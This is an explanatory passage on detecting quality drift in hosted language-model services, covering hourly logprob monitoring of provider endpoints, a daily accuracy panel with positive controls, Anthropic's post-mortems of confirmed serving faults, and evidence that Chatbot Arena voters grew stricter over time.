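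The later accuracy, 51.1%, could also reflect either a lost ability or a new habit. A model that can no longer identify primes and is guessing would score about 50% on yes-or-no questions. So would a model that answers "not prime" every time, if half the numbers in the test are prime. Both changes would be drift, but a different prompt might be enough to reverse a habit.

### Hourly checks on 189 endpoints

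Chauvin and colleagues ran the largest survey of supposedly fixed services. They checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. An endpoint is one provider's copy of one model. They used logprob tracking, which compares the probabilities of the first token in replies to a one-letter prompt.

They had no record of real changes to calibrate against, so they chose a very strict rule. Every hour, the monitor compared the latest 24 readings with the 24 before them. It tripped only if the average gap between the tokens' log probabilities met two conditions:

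- The gap was above 1.0, which means that a typical token's probability had changed by a factor of about 2.7.
- The gap was at least 12 standard deviations above its own running mean for that endpoint, calculated over 100 readings.

If the gaps were normally distributed, random variation would almost never reach 12 standard deviations. The margin allows for disturbances that a normal distribution does not describe, such as a day on different hardware.

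The monitor tripped 37 times in 42.8 endpoint-years. Even if every trip was false, the rate would be 0.86 false trips per endpoint-year, or about one in 10,000 hourly checks. (With only 37 events, the long-run rate could be as high as 1.2 per endpoint-year.) That is low for someone who depends on one endpoint, but anyone watching all 189 would have to investigate about three trips a week.

Three findings suggest that many of the trips reflected real changes. The 19 OpenAI endpoints had no trips in 6.9 endpoint-years. If every endpoint had false trips at the average rate of 0.86 a year, the chance of seeing none in that time would be about one in 400. Two of the suspected changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, which is unlikely to happen by chance if each endpoint's noise is independent. On one provider's copy of DeepSeek-R1, the most likely first token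 itself changed.

Another trip looks harmless because the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to a superficial change in the tokeniser, the program that converts between text and tokens.

In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some providers about the changes detected by then. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. These answers are consistent with the trips reflecting real changes, but do not confirm that any of them did.

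Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, accounted for 34 of the 37 trips. Most of the endpoints served such models, which explains only part of the difference. OpenAI, xAI and Azure had three trips in 11.3 endpoint-years, while the other seven providers had 34 in 31.5, about four times the rate. A customer who chooses an open model because its weights are fixed may therefore get a less stable service, since the provider can still change the software and settings around the weights.

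Nobody knows how many changes the monitor missed. In the laboratory, logprob tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but that result does not apply to the live rule, which is stricter. The live rule also uses a rolling baseline, so the monitor would probably not trip if a provider moved its traffic to a new version evenly over ten days. Neighbouring days would differ by only about a tenth of the full gap between the versions.

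Short faults are also harder to detect. A fault that lasts six hours fills only a quarter of the 24-reading window, so it has to be four times as large as a lasting change to pass the limit of 1.0. This makes the rule resistant to transient spikes, but it also delays the detection of lasting changes. If a lasting change produces a gap of 1.5 once it fills the window, the measured gap takes 16 hours to reach 1.0.

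A monitor can also lose access to the model it checks. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on the OpenRouter gateway. This blocked one-token checks there, though they still worked on OpenAI's own API.

### Seventy-eight questions a day

Logprob tracking can show that a service has changed but not whether its answers have got worse. Checking that requires grading the answers, which costs more. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, a 2025 project that gave five models a set of benchmark questions four times a day. It ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

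LiveNerf is a newer attempt, which NinjaHawk published on a personal blog with public logs. It began on 24 September 2026, about two and a half days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Every day it asks the model the same 78 contested questions, which the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. The first ten days serve as the baseline:

| Period | Accuracy | Reported change | Median length of output |
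|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–10 | 58.4% | | 588 tokens |
| Days 11–20 | 59.2% | +0.7 ± 1.8 points | 606 tokens |
| Days 21–30 | 57.1% | −1.5 ± 1.8 points | 594 tokens |

The ± figures are standard errors, and the reported changes differ slightly from the differences between the accuracies. Neither change comes near the 99% confidence that NinjaHawk had set in advance for declaring a change. By 27 October, LiveNerf had collected 34 days of data, and NinjaHawk had extended the planned run from 30 days to 45.

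These results rule out a large fall in accuracy on this panel, but not a moderate one. NinjaHawk puts the smallest detectable change at about 6.6 points for a ten-day period. This roughly matches the standard error, since a test at 99% confidence has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 3.4 standard errors, or 6.2 points. A change that begins halfway through a period must be twice as large to be detected, because it affects only half the readings. The baseline also starts after the launch, so LiveNerf cannot detect anything that changed in the first two days.

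NinjaHawk also ran positive controls, which few monitors of live services have done. One lowered the model's reasoning effort, a setting for how long it thinks before it answers. Another replaced Opus 5.5 with the older Opus 5:

| Known change | Accuracy | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| High effort to medium | −4.2 ± 3.9 points | −26% |
| High effort to low | −8.3 ± 4.5 points | −62% |
| Opus 5.5 to Opus 5 | −3.8 ± 6.3 points | about −23% |

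Tests of accuracy did not detect the reduction to low effort, the reduction to medium effort or the older model at the 99% level, which requires a change of 2.6 standard errors. These tests used less data than a ten-day period provides. If the estimated falls in accuracy are right, a ten-day comparison would detect the reduction to low effort about 98% of the time, the reduction to medium about 40% of the time and the older model about a third of the time. NinjaHawk therefore warns against using the instrument to claim that no such substitution has happened.

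Output length was a much better signal. Its median varied by only about 3% between the ten-day periods, while the smallest of the three known changes shortened the output by about 23%. A limit of 10%, for example, would have detected all three. But two comparisons are far too few to establish how often such a limit would trip falsely. Shorter answers are also not necessarily worse, so a trip would only be a reason to examine the answers for a decline.

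NinjaHawk kept the faulty questions in the panel because removing them halfway through would have changed the measurement, but planned a separate analysis to check their effect.

A standard error of 1.8 points between two ten-day averages implies that daily scores have a standard deviation of about 4 points. If scores fell by 4 points and stayed there, a ten-day comparison would have only about a 36% chance of tripping. The CUSUM from the earlier example would detect the fall in about ten days on average, if NinjaHawk knew the baseline exactly. But ten days of data leave the baseline uncertain by about a third of a daily standard deviation. If the baseline estimate were too high by that much, the CUSUM would trip falsely about every three months instead of every 931 days. A longer baseline would therefore help more than a more sophisticated rule.

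*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) compares live chatbots on matters of opinion by having them score the same items day after day. It measures drift as the average absolute difference between a chatbot's scores on two dates. After 25 days, drift was 0.46 to 0.62 points for Gemini and three versions of Claude, mostly less than the gap between two different chatbots on the same day. Drift reached 1.0 points for Mistral, which the study attributes to a change of system.

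Some of the 0.46 to 0.62 difference is inference noise, and measuring the same difference between two runs on one day would show how much. The chatbots could also search the web, so news about a president could change their scores without any change to the model.

### Faults that Anthropic confirmed

No provider has confirmed a trip from either monitor. The best public record of confirmed changes is Anthropic's two post-mortems. Neither monitor could have detected the faults they describe, because the survey did not cover Anthropic and LiveNerf had not yet started.

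| Fault | Dates | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to servers meant for very long inputs | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Server error that produced out-of-place tokens | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler bug that could drop the most likely token | 26 August to 12 September 2025 | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 |
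| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Claude Code users who kept the default |
| Earlier reasoning discarded at every turn | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Claude Code sessions left idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Claude Code, on three models |

Users noticed the 2025 faults before Anthropic's evaluations detected them. They began to complain in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. The company in effect applied a persistence rule to complaints, with a delay of about three weeks. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, dates the resolution to 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began.

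The first fault looked like noise because it affected so few requests. A monitor that sent Sonnet 4 one prompt an hour while 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers would have reached one of those servers about every five days. The next reading would almost always have been normal, so each bad reading would have looked like a transient spike, although the fault lasted a month. A rule that requires several bad readings in a row would have discarded nearly all of them.

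A monitor can detect such a fault by counting bad readings. If one reading in a thousand is normally bad, an hourly monitor averages 0.7 bad readings a month. The fault would raise that to 6.5 if every misdirected prompt gave a visibly bad answer. A rule that trips at five bad readings in a month would then catch the fault about three times in four and trip falsely about once in a hundred years. However, many of the affected answers were probably only slightly worse, which would make the fault harder to detect.

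Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", so after one message in a conversation had gone to the wrong server, later ones usually went there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted in this period, but some were affected much more than others. If a monitor sends all 400 prompts of a probe panel in one conversation, the fault may therefore affect nearly all of them or none. Starting a new conversation for each prompt makes the answers closer to independent.

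On 29 August a routine load-balancing change at Anthropic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped that day, but engineers did not connect them to the change. By then the other two faults had also started, and each had different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic writes that the combination looked like random, inconsistent degradation.

Even by itself, the compiler bug could make the same prompt work on one request and fail on the next, depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Each failure looked like inference noise, but the bug was a case of drift because it caused a lasting change in the distribution of answers.

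Anthropic gives several reasons why its evaluations missed these faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token does not always lead to a wrong final answer. The evaluations were noisy, and the company relied on them too much. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had met the problems. The company has since built more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the live service. It also added a test for unexpected characters, such as the Thai or Chinese characters that one fault had put into English replies. A program can look for these without using statistics.

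The length of a fault also affects whether a monitor can catch it. Willison (2025) mentions an earlier notice of a fault in Opus 4 and 4.1 that lasted 56.5 hours. A monitor that checks once a day would have taken two or three readings. A rule that needs three bad readings in a row could have tripped only about one time in three, however bad the answers were.

The 2026 faults differed in that two of the three were deliberate changes. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium to shorten users' waits, after its tests had shown only slightly lower intelligence. LiveNerf's first positive control made the same reduction on a later model, where the effect on accuracy was about one standard error and output fell by a quarter. An outside monitor of output length might well have detected the change in Claude Code, but Anthropic already knew about the change and had misjudged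 how much users would mind.

The bug that discarded earlier reasoning started only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, and then continued for the rest of that session. A probe panel of single questions has no idle sessions, so adding more prompts would not have revealed it. The bug also passed code reviews and automated tests. Two unrelated experiments hid it from Anthropic's own staff, who took over a week to find the cause. The bug also stopped the server from reusing stored calculations, which is easier to measure than forgetfulness. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits early.

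Several weeks of internal testing found no problem with the instruction to keep replies short. After complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. If that means three percentage points on a test where the model normally scores 80%, detecting the drop 80% of the time at the 5% significance level could take about 2,800 answers from each version. The drop is less than half the smallest drop LiveNerf can detect in ten days.

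The three faults only partly overlapped. None was active from 10 to 16 April, so a user could have seen Claude Code get worse, recover and get worse again within two weeks. The effort change affected most users, and the bug affected only some of them. A single average over all users would have made these patterns harder to see. Separate figures for new and resumed sessions would have made the bug easier to find.

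### Raters who become stricter

Complaints led Anthropic to real faults both times, but complaints can also increase when nothing has changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt and get answers from two anonymous models. Visitors vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad" before learning the models' names.

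The analysis was limited to the 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were fixed versions. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), from an average of 17.1%. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in each of 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

A simple model shows why this need not involve the AI systems. Let $q_a$ and $q_b$ be the quality of the two answers as the voter sees it, and $r$ the quality the voter demands. The voter rejects both when

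$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r$$

The share of rejections therefore rises if voters demand more, if they notice more flaws, or if the answers get worse. Chen and colleagues counted the first two as changes in the voter and tested for the third. Harder prompts explain little of the rise, which was still 1.57 points a month after adjusting for the prompts' language, subject, difficulty and length. Changes to the website do not explain it. The rise also appeared for models whose answers kept the same length (1.16 points a month) and for open-weight models (2.12 points), which suggests that it was not caused by providers altering the settings of supposedly fixed models.

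Individual voters became stricter over time, with rejections rising by 1.90 points a month among those who voted over at least a month. People who first voted in 2024 were also more likely to reject a given pair than people who first voted in 2023. But the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change in 2024, with a standard error of 0.13 points a month.

The data do not include the text of prompts or answers, so prompts may have become harder in ways the researchers could not measure. They identified voters by network address, which several people can share. The estimated rise ranged from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month depending on the method, but it was positive in all 28 versions of the analysis.

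Even the low end of that range would be a problem for a monitor based on user ratings. Suppose a service collects 400 ratings a day on an unchanged model, and 17% of them are bad. The daily rate of bad ratings has a standard deviation of 1.9 points. If raters become stricter and the rate rises by 1.7 points a month, the CUSUM from the earlier example has a false trip after about a month. The trip is false by the definition used here because the system has not changed, even if users really are less satisfied.

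Ratings also share disturbances, such as a news story or a surge of new visitors. When Chen and colleagues ignored disturbances common to all votes in a week, the standard error of their main estimate fell from 0.18 to 0.07. More than four-fifths of the variance therefore came from shared disturbances, which more votes in the same week would not have averaged out. Some of these disturbances are sudden. In August 2024, traffic to the site rose by almost a third, and the share of "both are bad" votes jumped. A jump in complaints therefore doesn't prove there is a fault, though it is better evidence of one than a slow rise.

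Comparison with unchanged reference models can remove most of the trend. For each of 18 fixed models with many votes, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change in strictness from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the model's own results. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 appeared to have become significantly worse. Afterwards, three did, and one appeared to have improved. A 5% test should give about one false result among 18 models, so the correction reduces false trips, but not to the nominal rate.

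A service can also ask users to compare answers instead of rating them. If it keeps an old version running, it can show users unlabelled answers from the old and current versions and record which they prefer. Users' rising standards should have little effect on that choice, while a decline in the current version would shift it towards the old one. The comparison would not reveal a server fault that damages both versions equally, so the service would still need a fixed panel with a known baseline.
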